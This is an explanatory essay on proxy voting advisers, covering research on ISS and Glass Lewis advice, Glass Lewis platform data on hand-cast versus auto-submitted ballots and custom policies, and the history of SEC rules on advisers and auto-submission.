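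For each ballot item, the baseline was the vote of funds that had neither downloaded the filing nor bought advice from ISS or Glass Lewis. Suppose 60 percent of those funds support a proposal, but only 40 percent of the funds that downloaded the filing do. If 50 percent of an adviser's customers support it, the advice has moved them part of the way toward an informed vote. If 75 percent do, it has moved them in the wrong direction.

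Across more than six million votes by 155 fund families, ISS's advice moved votes in the informed direction on 47 percent of items and Glass Lewis's on 54 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. On proposals about pay, the figures were 48 and 57 percent.

These scores probably understate how much both advisers know. Only a few informed funds vote on a typical item, so chance decides many of the comparisons and pulls every score toward 50 percent. But chance does not explain why ISS falls below 50. Funds that download filings are also larger and hold bigger stakes, so they may have had different views before they read anything. To account for this, Matsusaka and Shu checked whether the same fund family, in the same year, voted differently on ten common governance topics at companies whose filings it had downloaded. It did, but the difference was smaller than in the simple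 comparison. Matsusaka and Shu call their evidence an initial case that needs more research. It is safer to conclude that ISS's advice was a poor substitute for reading the filing than that it was worse than nothing.

Funds that buy such advice may mainly be paying to have their votes cast. Matsusaka and Shu cite estimates of $69,000 on average for the advice alone and $161,000 for casting the votes, based on what several large public pension funds paid. A fund that needs cheap voting services may not care much about the recommendations that come with them.

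That indifference gives advisers room to slant their recommendations. Matsusaka and Shu suspect that ISS leans toward the wishes of socially responsible funds, which do care about recommendations and want to sway the customers who don't. They found that ISS's advice usually moved votes in the direction those funds prefer, but they present the motive as a conjecture. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) offers a less accusatory explanation, based on a model in which competing advisers tailor their advice to the average investor. This can pull results away from what fully informed shareholders would choose.

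Advice may be slanted even when all shareholders want the same thing. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (Malenko, Malenko and Spatt, 2026) models an adviser that publishes its recommendations to everyone and sells its research reports to subscribers. The adviser gains from slanting its recommendations against the more likely option, because shareholders will pay more for advice when a vote is closer. It also gains from keeping the reports accurate, because it sells them. If the model is right, a manager who follows the recommendation without reading the report relies on the less trustworthy of the two.

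### When each voter improves and the group gets worse

Even honest advice from a well-informed adviser can lead to worse decisions. In *Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko and Malenko (2019) model shareholders who can pay to research a proposal themselves, buy the adviser's recommendation, do both or do neither before voting. Each shareholder considers only its own costs and gains. Some buy the recommendation and stop doing research. Any error in the recommendation then affects all their votes, whereas errors in their own research could offset one another.

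The advice therefore has to be good enough to make up for the research it displaces. In the model, shareholders rely too much on an adviser with poor information. If the adviser is very accurate, they may use it too little, because the adviser maximises its profit by restricting sales. In an earlier version, Malenko and Malenko state that an adviser can worsen decisions even if it knows more than any shareholder and nobody has a conflict of interest.

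A small example shows how this can happen. Five voters must choose between two options, one of which is right. Each does some research and is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9 percent
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0 percent
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8 percent

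If five voters judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 83.7 percent of the time. If all five instead follow an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time, each voter does better, but the majority is right only 80 percent of the time because nobody is left to outvote the adviser when it is wrong.

The damage depends on how many voters follow, if the adviser's errors are independent of theirs:

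| Voters who follow the adviser | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| One | 86.3% |
| Two | 84.7% |
| Three or more | 80.0% |

One follower improves the result, because the adviser's better judgement replaces a weaker one and four independent votes remain. With three followers, the adviser controls the result, and the other two voters can stop their research without changing it. Returning to independent voting is also hard. If all five voters follow the adviser and one resumes research, the other four still decide every vote, so that voter does the extra work for no benefit. Three of the five would have to resume research before the result improved.

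The group does best when it uses both the adviser's recommendation and the voters' own judgment. If it adopts the recommendation unless at least four of the five voters, judging independently, disagree, it is right 88.1 percent of the time, more often than either the voters or the adviser alone. A recommendation that stands by default can therefore lead to good decisions, provided that the people who could overturn it have done their own reading.

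The example assumes that one option is right for everyone, that all votes count equally and that the voters' errors are independent. Real shareholders hold unequal stakes and want different things. Their errors may also coincide, for example if they all read the same misleading company filing. If their errors coincided completely, five voters would do no better than one, and following the adviser would raise the group's chance of being right from 70 percent to 80.

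The result also reverses if the adviser is right more than 83.7 percent of the time, or if the adviser stays at 80 percent but each of the five voters is right less than about 67 percent of the time. At 60 percent, for example, the independent majority is right only 68.3 percent of the time. If each voter is right 70 percent of the time, adding voters makes the independent majority more accurate. With 101 voters it is almost never wrong, so even a very good adviser would be a poor replacement for them.

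In the model in *Proxy Advisory Firms*, the vote can get worse even though investors are free to decide how they use advisers. The paper cites this freedom, along with the sophistication of institutional investors, as a common defence of advisers. But the choice between researching a vote and following an adviser may be unrealistic, because many small funds would not do the research even if proxy advisers vanished. They would vote with management or guess, and for them a mediocre adviser may be an improvement, as Malenko and Shen point out.

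The same caution applies to the estimate that ISS moves a quarter of say-on-pay votes. In the table, a quarter falls between one and two followers out of five, where following does no harm. That holds only if the other voters judge for themselves, but many of them back management by habit.

*The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* tested the crowding-out argument by examining company values. The advisers' influence neither raised nor lowered value where shareholders had reason to do costly research of their own, but it could raise value where ownership was dispersed. The lack of measurable harm where shareholders had reason to do research counts against a strong version of the argument. The gain under dispersed ownership makes sense, since small shareholders would probably have done little research anyway and so had little independent judgement to lose.

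## One adviser's voting platform: when funds vote by hand

The harm done by a proxy adviser's influence depends partly on how many clients still look at their ballots. A voting platform's logs are better evidence of this than counts of how often clients agree with the adviser, because they record the date each ballot was submitted. Hu and colleagues obtained such logs from Glass Lewis for the institutions that voted through its platform, Viewpoint, between 2011 and 2017. Their main sample has 333 institutions, which cast 4.8 million ballots for 25,046 funds at more than 31,000 meetings of US companies.

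Most of these clients are traditional asset managers; hedge funds and pension funds each make up roughly a tenth. Many of the "funds" are probably accounts that a manager runs for a single client, and half of the funds held less than $2.5 million of US shares. The data were anonymous, but the researchers could see when a fund submitted each ballot and whether the ballot departed from Glass Lewis's benchmark recommendations on at least one item. They could not see which item.

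### Telling a hand-cast ballot from an automatic one

With the usual setting, the platform casts an untouched ballot four days before the meeting, or six days before a Monday meeting, because the weekend brings the voting deadline forward. Hu and colleagues counted a ballot as auto-submitted if it went in on that day or on another date the fund had chosen for auto-submission. They counted the rest, 36 percent of all ballots, as manual.

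Hu and colleagues treat manual submission as a measure of attention, an idea they developed in companion work on the timing of votes. Their method misclassifies some ballots by counting any that a person submits four days before the meeting as automatic. The records also list auto-submission settings by institution rather than by fund, and some institutions had several settings. In the companion work, ballots bunched four days before the meeting even at institutions that had supposedly turned auto-submission off or set it to happen immediately. The researchers count those ballots as automatic too.

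To check the date-based measure, they looked at funds without custom policies, whose ballots the platform fills in with the benchmark recommendations. Of the ballots they had classed as automatic, 95.4 percent matched the benchmark on every item, compared with 74.5 percent of the manual ones. After allowing for each fund's habits in a given year and towards a given company, manual ballots were still about 19 percentage points more likely to depart from the benchmark, so the gap doesn't seem to come only from some funds being more diligent than others.

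If the sorting were perfect, every ballot classed as automatic would match the benchmark, because the platform never departs from it on its own. The 4.6 percent that didn't match give a rough idea of the error. Manual ballots departed from the benchmark 25.5 percent of the time. If the misclassified ones did too, about 18 percent (4.6 ÷ 25.5) of the ballots classed as automatic were really cast by a person. If the error were that large across the whole sample, the true share of hand-cast ballots would be around 47 percent rather than 36. Errors in the other direction, where the platform submitted a ballot on a date the researchers didn't know about, would lower that estimate.

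The check is also a little circular. A fund on the benchmark policy cannot change a vote without touching the ballot, so changed votes are bound to appear among the manual ballots. The check shows that the dates identify the ballots somebody touched, but not whether that person read anything. Three-quarters of the manual ballots left every recommendation unchanged. Some of those must have followed a proper reading that found nothing to object to, and others probably took one click. Edgar download records like those Matsusaka and Shu used might help separate the two, but without names the researchers could not match the ballots to the downloads.

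### What gets a ballot opened

Funds voted by hand more often at some meetings than at others. Hu and colleagues compared meetings within the same fund and year. Manual voting was about 6 points higher when Glass Lewis opposed management on at least one item, and about 3 points higher when ISS did. It was more than 13 points higher for special meetings, which companies call outside the annual schedule, often to approve a merger. It was another 6 points higher for meetings linked to an activist investor's campaign, though only 3 when the comparison also accounted for the fund's usual attention to that company.

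The amount of money at stake had little effect on whether funds voted manually. Doubling a fund's holding raised manual voting by less than one percentage point, and the holding would have to be about 160 times as large to match the effect of a single objection from Glass Lewis. The effect would presumably be stronger if funds chose what to read based on the money involved.

These comparisons don't show whether the disputed meeting itself drew the funds' attention, because funds may already watch companies that get into disputes. The researchers therefore ran a difference-in-differences test, which compares a change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose the funds that own shares in a certain retailer cast 30 percent of their ballots on it by hand in 2013 and 40 percent in 2014, when ISS first opposes one of its directors. Over the same two years, these funds'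 rate at companies without disputes rises from 30 to 33 percent. Subtracting that three-point rise from the retailer's ten-point rise leaves seven points as the estimated effect of the dispute.

The test uses companies that had exactly one disputed meeting of a given type in the period and companies that had none. It assumes that without the dispute, manual voting would have changed in the same way in both groups. Manual voting did follow the same trend in both groups in the years before the dispute, which supports the assumption. Disputes arose in different years at different companies, which can distort a simple pooled comparison. A second version of the test, shown in the last column, deals with this by comparing each year's newly disputed companies only with companies that never had such a dispute.

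| Type of meeting | Share of all meetings | Rise in manual voting, same fund and year | Rise in the before-and-after test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass Lewis opposes management | 44% | 6.3 points | 7.5 points |
| ISS opposes management | 40% | 2.8 points | 5.5 points |
| Special meeting | 8% | 13.6 points | 12.2 points |
| Linked to an activist | 3% | 6.2 points | 5.8 points |

The figure for ISS is higher in the last column partly because the test considers one type of dispute at a time. ISS and Glass Lewis often object at the same meeting, so the ISS figure includes some of the response to Glass Lewis. The extra attention also lasted, with manual voting at the company staying between 2 and 3 points above its earlier level in each of the four years after ISS's objection.

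Hu and colleagues avoid claiming that the adviser's objection caused the rise. A fund may have reacted to the weak board or odd pay plan that prompted the objection, which it might have noticed on its own. Still, the largest response was to special meetings, and funds don't need a proxy adviser to know that a merger vote is coming.

### Custom policies that settle votes in advance

About 80 percent of the funds had a custom policy, counting the 1.4 percent that used a ready-made one. Only 55 percent of the institutions had custom policies for any of their funds, but these were the larger institutions and held 90 percent of the sample's assets. At the average meeting, funds with custom policies cast 76 percent of the shares voted through the platform. The nearest figure for ISS, which its general counsel gave to Congress, is 86 percent of the shares it processed in 2022. These figures support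 the advisers' 2018 statement to the SEC that most voting followed clients' own policies.

Custom policies vary in how much they change the benchmark, though. Glass Lewis grades its clients' policies as low, medium or high in customisation, and a low grade means a few tweaks. More than half of the institutions with custom policies were in the low grade. Their auto-submitted ballots matched the benchmark 91 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for funds with no custom policy and 67 percent for those in the medium and high grades.

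An elaborate policy can take a good deal of thought, but whoever writes it does that thinking before the season starts, without any particular company's papers in front of them. Glass Lewis's policy team gave the researchers an example about the number of women on a board. The benchmark policy might call for a vote against the head of the nominating committee whenever that number falls below a set threshold. A client could apply the rule only to companies whose shares have lagged their peers over one or three years, and use different thresholds in different countries. If the head of the committee is not up for election that year, the client's policy could direct the vote against the chair of the board instead.

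Hu and colleagues measured how often custom policies depart from the benchmark without human review by examining the auto-submitted ballots of funds with such policies. Only 74.4 percent of these ballots matched the benchmark on every item (by coincidence, nearly the same figure as for manual ballots without a custom policy). The rate fell to 63 percent at meetings with a shareholder proposal on governance and 59 percent at those with one on environmental or social matters.

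Their counts of ballots make it possible to work out how much each group contributes. Ready-made policies count as custom here.

| Group of ballots | Share of all ballots | Matched the benchmark on every item |
|---|---|---|
| No custom policy, auto-submitted | 13% | 95.4% |
| No custom policy, manual | 3% | 74.5% |
| Custom policy, auto-submitted | 51% | 74.4% |
| Custom policy, manual | 32% | 52.1% |

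Half of all ballots were cast automatically under a custom policy. A quarter of those departed from the benchmark, and they make up about 44 percent of all departures in the data. Researchers who could see only the votes would have taken these departures as signs of independent reading, as Iliev and Lowry did with departures from ISS's advice. The error estimated above means that people cast some of these ballots by hand, but even with a generous allowance for that error, disagreement with an adviser is poor evidence that anyone opened the ballot.

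A custom policy lets a fund vote its own views with less work at each meeting, an effect that Hu and colleagues call substitution. This works well only if the policy votes as the fund would by hand. To test this, they scored how far each fund leaned from the benchmark on environmental and social proposals, governance proposals and management's own proposals, once using its automatic ballots and once using its manual ones. They call the relation between the two scores strong. It is statistically clear, but the manual scores explain only 10 to 13 percent of the variation in the automatic ones across funds. A tight match was unlikely because the scores are noisy and funds choose which meetings to vote on by hand. Even so, a fund's custom policy seems to be a fairly loose guide to how it votes by hand.

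Some institutions have custom policies for only some of their funds, which offers another way to see whether a custom policy substitutes for voting by hand. Funds with custom policies voted by hand 16 points more often than other funds across the whole sample, but 14 points less often than other funds at the same institution. The likely explanation is that institutions that care about voting tend both to buy custom policies and to vote by hand. Within such an institution, a central team votes the ordinary funds' shares together, while a fund with unusual aims, typically environmental or social, follows its own policy without separate research. Consistent with this, the custom funds at these institutions tended to vote on different days from the rest and were much more favourable to environmental and social proposals. Only eight institutions had both kinds of fund, and the researchers caution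 against relying on the result. The central team may also have read the company's papers when voting for its other funds, so the custom funds' automatic votes may be better informed than they appear.

### How a custom policy can direct attention

Staff could use the time a custom policy saves on routine items to review disputed ones. Hu and colleagues call this complementarity and see several ways it could happen. In the simplest, staff who no longer check every auditor approval have more time to review a merger.

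Clients with custom policies can also set more elaborate alerts, for instance for companies in which they hold a large stake. Glass Lewis' *Custom Policy for Proxy Voting* advertises an alert for environmental, social and governance controversies, and promises clients the confidence of "never missing the most material meetings and votes". Alerts can't fully guarantee that, because Glass Lewis must first recognise the controversy.

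Last, a client with a custom policy sees two recommendations, its own and the benchmark, and a disagreement between them can be a reason to look closer. The researchers built a small model to show why, and an example with invented numbers illustrates its logic.

Glass Lewis's benchmark opposes directors who sit on too many boards, and is right about them 80 percent of the time. A fund gains 1 from a vote for a good director and loses 1 from a vote for a bad one. The fund also cares about how well the board oversees environmental risks. Half of all boards do this well, which adds 0.62 to the value of a vote for the director. A vote against is always worth zero. Before voting, the fund can pay for research to learn both whether the director is good and whether the board's oversight is good.

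- Without a custom policy, the fund sees only the objection and votes against. Research pays off if the director turns out to be good, which has a 20 percent chance. The fund then switches its vote and gains 1, plus an average of 0.31 for oversight. Research is worth 0.2 × 1.31 = 0.26.
- With a custom policy and poor oversight, both recommendations are against. Research could still reveal a good director, but there is no bonus for oversight, so it is worth only 0.2 × 1 = 0.20.
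- With a custom policy and good oversight, the custom recommendation is to vote for the director and the benchmark is against. The pre-filled vote is now "for", and there is an 80 percent chance that the director is bad and the vote costs 0.38 (1 minus 0.62). Research would prevent that loss, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.30.

If research costs 0.28, the fund without a custom policy never does any after an objection. The fund with one does research after an objection only when the two recommendations disagree. Disagreement marks a close call, in which the custom recommendation beats a vote against by only 0.02 on average, so the fund has good reason to doubt it.

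The example depends on carefully chosen numbers, which weakens the argument. With a benchmark that is right 80 percent of the time, disagreement prompts extra research only if the fund values good oversight at between 0.60 and 0.67. Below that range, the custom recommendation never departs from the benchmark, and above it, the fund is confident enough in its own policy to do less research than before. Real funds are more varied, and Hu and colleagues expect alerts and saved time to matter too. They could not tell which of these factors had an effect, because they had no data on the alerts clients had set or on the custom recommendations.

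Funds with custom policies reacted much more strongly to disputed meetings than other funds did. The table shows the percentage of ballots each group cast by hand.

| Type of meeting | No custom policy | Custom policy | Ready-made policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meetings | 21% | 40% | 4% |
| Glass Lewis opposes management | 22% | 46% | 5% |
| ISS opposes management | 21% | 46% | 5% |
| Special meeting | 23% | 48% | 7% |
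| Linked to an activist | 21% | 56% | 6% |

Funds without a custom policy were only slightly more likely to vote by hand when a meeting was contentious or unusual. After adjusting for each fund's habits, their manual voting rose by about 2 percentage points when Glass Lewis opposed management and 3 for a special meeting, while an objection from ISS made no clear difference. Nearly all the responses described earlier therefore came from funds with custom policies. The platform offered every client a basic alert for negative recommendations at no extra charge. It is unclear how many switched it on, but its availability evidently did not lead many clients without custom policies to vote by hand.

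The difference in the middle column can't be credited entirely to the custom policy, because an institution with a good stewardship team is more likely to buy one and would probably watch a disputed merger closely without it. To allow for this, the researchers compared funds that cast the same overall share of ballots by hand. Those with custom policies still devoted more of their manual votes to disputed meetings. General diligence is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, though two teams that vote by hand equally often can still differ in how well they choose which ballots to handle that way.

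Comparing the same fund before and after it adopted a custom policy would give better evidence, but Glass Lewis had not kept a history of clients' policies, and clients rarely switched. Hu and colleagues mostly classified funds by their status in 2022, several years after the last vote in the data. The classification is probably sound, because only one institution changed status between 2020 and 2022 and the voting patterns from 2011 to 2017 show no sudden breaks. But because almost no clients switched, nobody can tell what a custom policy would do for a client that doesn't already care about voting.

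### Ready-made policies

The 347 funds on ready-made policies provide the closest thing to an answer. They used five policies, with names such as Catholic, Public Pension and Taft-Hartley (for union pension money). A ready-made policy cost less than a tailored one, and the client didn't have to write anything.

Ready-made policies can differ widely from the benchmark. By Glass Lewis's figures, the benchmark opposes directors in 2.1 percent of cases, while the Public Pension policy opposes them in 18.5 percent. Auto-submitted ballots from funds on ready-made policies matched the benchmark only about half the time, the lowest rate of any group. The rate fell to a third when the ballot had an environmental or social proposal.

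Funds on ready-made policies voted by hand less often than any other group, only 4 percent of the time and 5 to 7 percent at disputed meetings. They typically held stakes in about twice as many companies as other funds did, so checking each ballot would have taken more work. The model also predicts that a fund that cares little about any single vote will use a policy purely to save effort. That fits these funds, although they plainly cared about something, since they didn't take the benchmark. They chose their principles once and left the platform to apply them to several dozen companies, including those where an activist was trying to replace the board.

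Such policies were rare up to 2017, probably because the menu was short and mostly favoured environmental and social causes over management. The menu has since grown, and some asset managers now offer similar ones to their own investors. Glass Lewis's plan to drop its benchmark from 2027 could increase demand for these policies, since clients that don't want to write a policy or pay for one will need a replacement. It could also give clients less reason to look closely at a vote, because those that see only one recommendation won't come across conflicting ones.

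### Would banning auto-submission help?

American regulators have considered banning pre-filled ballots and auto-submission, hoping that managers would then do their own research. Hu and colleagues think a ban could have the opposite effect. They argue that auto-submission is part of what makes a custom policy worth paying for, so without it some funds would go back to the benchmark, and the adviser's standard view would have more influence. A team that had to handle every ballot would also have less time for the few that deserve attention.

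ECGI, a European research network on corporate governance, reviewed the study in *Custom proxy advice and the architecture of shareholder voice*. The review goes further, presenting auto-submission as a possible aid to good stewardship and describing funds with custom policies as using their advisers as "intelligent filters". That description fits the funds in the middle column of the table above fairly well, but not those in the columns on either side, which hardly adjusted their attention.

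The first part of the argument is stronger against a ban on pre-filled ballots than against a ban on auto-submission alone. If the platform could still fill in votes under a fund's custom policy, someone would only have to press a button to submit them. The average institution with custom policies in the study had 68 funds, and the average fund with one held 51 companies, which makes about 3,500 ballots a year. Submitting them by hand would take 58 hours at a minute each. That is inconvenient, but it would hardly make a large asset manager give up its own voting rules. Institutions with hundreds of funds would need more time, unless the platform let them submit ballots in batches.

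The second part assumes that staff would spend time on the extra ballots. If they did, they would have less time for mergers and contested elections, as Hu and colleagues fear. If they just clicked to submit, little research would be lost and none gained, and manual submission would no longer be a sign of attention because every ballot would be submitted that way. The funds that a ban mainly targets seem more likely to just click, since they seldom open a ballot now. The study can't show which would happen because no fund in it lost access to auto-submission, and the researchers leave the overall costs and benefits of a ban to future work.

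Neither part of the argument is a strong objection to a narrower rule that would stop auto-submission only at disputed meetings. Such a rule would still affect many ballots. At meetings where Glass Lewis opposed management, funds with custom policies submitted 54 percent of their ballots automatically, and funds without them submitted 78 percent. Disputes would be hard to define, though, since Glass Lewis alone objected to something at 44 percent of all meetings.

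## US rules that made following advice safe, then asked for review

Any American rule against auto-submission would have to undo a habit that earlier rules encouraged. From 1988, regulators treated voting as part of an asset manager's duty to its clients. In 2004, SEC staff told managers that they could rebut a charge of self-interest by voting as an outside adviser recommended. Following the advice became the choice a cautious lawyer would recommend, though nobody told managers to cast ballots without reading them. Since 2014, the SEC has tried several times to bring back some review.

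### A duty to vote

The Department of Labor, which oversees company pension plans, acted first. During the takeover battles of the 1980s, shareholder votes began to decide who controlled large companies, and chief executives lobbied one another over those votes, according to *Proxy Voting by ERISA Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020). The danger was that an executive would vote the company pension plan's shares as a favour to another executive.

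In February 1988 the Department of Labor wrote to the retirement board of Avon, the cosmetics company, that voting the plan's shares was part of managing its money. Whoever managed the money therefore had to vote for the benefit of the plan's members. The department's *Interpretive Bulletins Relating to the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (1994) summarises the letter and adds a point largely lost in later practice: a manager remains responsible even when it follows someone else's directions or delegates the vote.

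A second letter, sent in 1990 to Robert Monks of ISS, made the duty harder to avoid. The department said that if a contract excused the manager from voting but didn't forbid it, the manager still had sole responsibility for the votes. The people who appointed the manager also had to be able to review its individual votes as well as its procedures. This standard was demanding, but a manager could produce a list of votes much more easily than evidence that anyone had thought about them.

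The SEC applied a similar duty to every manager registered with it that votes clients' shares. Under the SEC's *Proxy Voting by Investment Advisers* (2003), a manager must have written voting policies designed to serve its clients' interests, describe them to clients, and tell clients how to find out how it voted. The SEC said a manager's duty of care included a duty "to monitor corporate events and to vote the proxies". It also said that a manager who missed some votes would not necessarily be at fault, and that skipping a vote could be right when voting cost the client more than it was worth.

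Managers accepted the duty but mostly ignored the exception. Daly (2026) observed in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* that almost all their policies now promise to vote on everything. One reason is probably that a manager who votes as advised can cite the recommendation, while one who skips a vote has to defend a judgement about costs and benefits. In the full speech on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Daly described managers of computer-driven funds who consider most votes irrelevant to their strategy but cast them anyway because it seems "safer". A companion rule in 2003 also made mutual funds publish their votes, which let outsiders see whether a fund had voted but not whether anyone there had read the proposal.

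The record-keeping rules had the same weakness. A manager had to keep its policies, the companies' proxy statements, its votes, clients' requests for information and any documents it had prepared that were material to a decision. The SEC let managers rely on its Edgar database for the proxy statements and on a voting service for the record of votes. A manager that had prepared no analysis could therefore comply with these rules even if nobody on its staff had opened a ballot.

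### How advice could "cleanse" a vote

The 2003 rule was mainly about conflicts of interest. An asset manager might run a manufacturer's pension plan and also hold the manufacturer's shares for other clients. If it votes against the chief executive's pay, it may lose the pension contract. The SEC offered several ways to show that such a conflict had not decided the vote. The manager could, for instance, disclose the conflict and get its clients' consent, or apply a fixed policy that left little room for discretion. It could also commit in advance to following the recommendations of an independent third party.

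Egan-Jones, a small proxy adviser, then asked the SEC's staff whether an adviser still counted as "independent" if it also earned fees from the companies whose ballots it analysed. Its letter quoted a pension fund official who thought the two businesses "can't coexist". The staff replied in *Egan-Jones Proxy Services* (2004) that such fees generally would not affect the adviser's independence from the manager. They wrote that a recommendation from a truly independent firm "may cleanse the vote" of the manager's conflict, even if the recommendation suited the manager.

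The staff required a manager to establish that an adviser was competent and impartial before following its advice. The manager's procedures should also make the adviser disclose its dealings with a company, such as the fees it had received. ISS, which sold governance tools to companies through a separate division, asked for a less laborious option. The SEC's *Institutional Shareholder Services, Inc* (2004), a reply dated the same day as the request, allowed a manager to instead review the adviser's general procedures for handling conflicts, check that they worked, and keep that assessment up to date.

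After that, a manager could limit most of its checking to the advisory firm as a whole. This is a sensible way to choose a supplier, but it doesn't catch a bad recommendation about a particular company.

The letters also gave managers a reason not to disagree with the adviser. If ISS opposes the manufacturer's pay plan and the manager follows that advice, nobody will suspect favouritism. If the manager reads the plan, decides that ISS has misunderstood it and votes in favour, it has to show that the pension contract played no part. The protection applies only when the manager gives up its discretion, so the simplest policy for a manager with conflicts at many companies is to follow the adviser everywhere.

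Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman, thought the letters had defeated the purpose of the rule. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2013), Pitt believed the SEC had hoped managers would state a voting policy and let others judge how well they kept to it. The Egan-Jones letter suggested that the policy could simply be to vote as a proxy adviser recommended. The blog therefore put the chances of SEC enforcement in this area at "slim to none". The SEC had brought at least one case, which it settled with Intech, an asset manager, in 2009, but the fault there was that Intech's written policies didn't explain how it would handle conflicts.

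The letters addressed only a manager's duty of loyalty, which concerns whose interests the vote serves. A manager also owes clients a duty of care, and an adviser can be independent and still be wrong. Many managers seem to have missed this distinction. Akin Gump's *SEC Guidance on Proxy Voting for Investment Advisers and Proxy Advisory Firms* reports that they read the two letters as requiring a vote on every matter, which neither letter does, and relied on proxy advisers to meet both duties.

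Daly, formally speaking only as an official, has since accepted part of the blame on the SEC's behalf. Daly said the SEC's past actions may have led managers to see proxy advisers as a "de facto regulatory safe harbor", meaning a practice that protects whoever follows it from being found in breach. Daly called the letters "something of a road map" for outsourcing votes and said the SEC had been too slow to act when outsourcing spread from conflicted votes to ordinary ones. Daly is a critic of proxy advisers and was speaking for an administration that wants to curb them, but criticizing the SEC went against the agency's own interest, and the criticism matches what Pitt had said years earlier. Davis Polk's *Commissioner Gallagher Says SEC Rules Led Rise Proxy Advisory Firms* reports a similar view from a serving commissioner.

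This testimony can't establish how much of the habit the rules caused. Shu's counts of robo-voting begin in 2006, after the letters, so they don't show how common it was before. Cost would have pushed small managers toward advisers anyway, particularly once say on pay multiplied the votes. The 2003 rule covers any registered manager with authority to vote, not just mutual fund managers, yet many of the private-wealth managers that Iliev and Lowry studied side with management instead of an adviser. The rules made following advice legally safer, but cost and convenience also influenced which managers did so.

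### Asking managers to look

The SEC's later measures bore on managers in different ways, and several did not last.

| Measure | What a manager had to do differently | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff bulletin, 2014 | Check samples of past votes, review its voting policy every year and assess its adviser's competence | The SEC still cited it in 2026 |
| Withdrawal of the 2004 letters, 2018 | Stop relying on the letters | The letters remain withdrawn |
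| Guidance, 2019 | Investigate before voting, and consider checking pre-filled votes and studying contested items more closely | The SEC supplemented it in 2026 |
| Proposed rule, 2019 | Nothing yet; one option would have made managers submit some ballots by hand | The SEC adopted a milder rule |
| Rule on advisers, 2020 | Nothing directly, but it would receive notice of companies' replies to the advice | The SEC removed this part in 2022 |
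| Supplement on auto-submission, 2020 | Consider replies it knew about, and consider telling clients about auto-submission | The SEC withdrew it in 2022 |

The 2014 bulletin followed four years of consultation. Breheny, Gerber and colleagues (2014) told their law firm's clients in *SEC Staff Issues Guidance on Proxy Voting Matters Relevant to Investment Advisers* that the bulletin generally confirmed what the industry already thought. They said managers would probably have to take some extra steps, such as sampling votes, but they did not expect much effect on the voting system.

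The bulletin's more radical point was that managers need not vote at all when they and their client agree that voting isn't worth the cost. A commentator in FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Staff Bulletin on Proxy Voting (with Lofchie Comment)* reasoned that managers who felt free to skip votes would stop paying for advice about them, and that advisers would lose power. Twelve years later, Daly was still hearing from managers who felt compelled to vote on things they considered unimportant, apparently because they thought skipping votes was risky.

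SEC staff withdrew the two 2004 letters on 13 September 2018, according to Mondaq's *SEC Withdraws Proxy Advisory Letters* (2018). Mondaq's *SEC Withdraws Two No-Action Letters Regarding Use of Proxy Advisory Firms* quotes their stated reason, which was "to facilitate the discussion" at a forthcoming roundtable. The withdrawal removed the wording about cleansing a vote but left the 2003 release in place, including the passage on independent recommendations that the letters had interpreted.

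In its *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019), the SEC wrote that outside advice might reduce a manager's conflict of interest, but the manager still had to decide in the client's interest. The SEC said the manager should investigate enough to avoid voting on materially wrong or incomplete information, and should consider whether mergers and contested board elections need company-specific analysis beyond its general voting rules. It also suggested that managers who use a voting platform check a sample of pre-filled votes before they are submitted.

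Sampling can catch clerical mistakes if the sample is large. The guidance cites an industry figure of 1,504 proposals at US companies for the average fund in the 2017 season. If the platform filled in 15 of those votes contrary to the fund's policy, a random sample of 50 would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of the 15, and a sample of 300 would have about a 96 percent chance. But the check tests whether the platform applied the policy correctly, so a pre-filled vote will pass the check even if the policy gives the wrong answer for an unusual company.

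Closer analysis of contested items is nearer to a real review, because someone has to consider the particular decision. But the SEC let managers choose which items qualify, and phrased most of its suggestions as things a manager "could" or "should consider" doing. It was also evidently willing to accept a default with very little review, as long as the client knew about it. For example, with informed consent, a client and manager may agree that the manager will vote as the company's management recommends unless one of them decides otherwise.

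Davis Polk's *SEC Issues Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019) warned that some companies would be disappointed by the lack of a general statement that managers need not vote every time. It also noted significant new burdens for managers who do vote, particularly those who use advisers. A small fund could respond by reading more, but buying a compliance package from its adviser would be cheaper. Glass Lewis published a guide to help clients carry out the checks the SEC had described, and reported that many had used the period before the 2020 season to review their policies. These reviews are evidence of more work on policies, but they don't show whether clients did more work on ballots.

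### The proposal to switch off auto-submission

Along with the guidance, the SEC declared that proxy advice generally counts as "solicitation", the legal term for asking shareholders for their votes. Anyone who solicits votes must file documents with the SEC unless an exemption applies. Proxy advisers relied on exemptions, so the SEC could regulate them by attaching conditions to those exemptions. ISS sued in October 2019, arguing that the SEC had exceeded its powers (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Rules on Proxy Voting Advice and Shareholder Proposals*, 2019).

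The SEC proposed its conditions the next month. In a fact sheet, the SEC (2019) said it wanted advice to be accurate, transparent and materially complete. Advisers would have to disclose their conflicts in detail and let companies review and respond to the advice before clients received it. The SEC also asked whether advisers should have to disable auto-submission on their platforms when a company had responded, or lose their exemption. Managers would then have to submit those ballots by hand.

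A company's response is a clearer trigger than a "disputed meeting", because either the company has responded or it hasn't. But it favours management, which has no reason to answer advice that supports it. Pre-filled votes for management would still be submitted automatically, while those against would wait for someone to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pay plan would receive 70 votes for and 30 against, and that 20 of the 30 come from auto-submission. If the company responds and half of those 20 are never submitted, support rises from 70 percent to 78 percent (70 of 90 votes), though nobody has changed their mind. A fairer rule would stop auto-submission of all votes on the item, both for and against.

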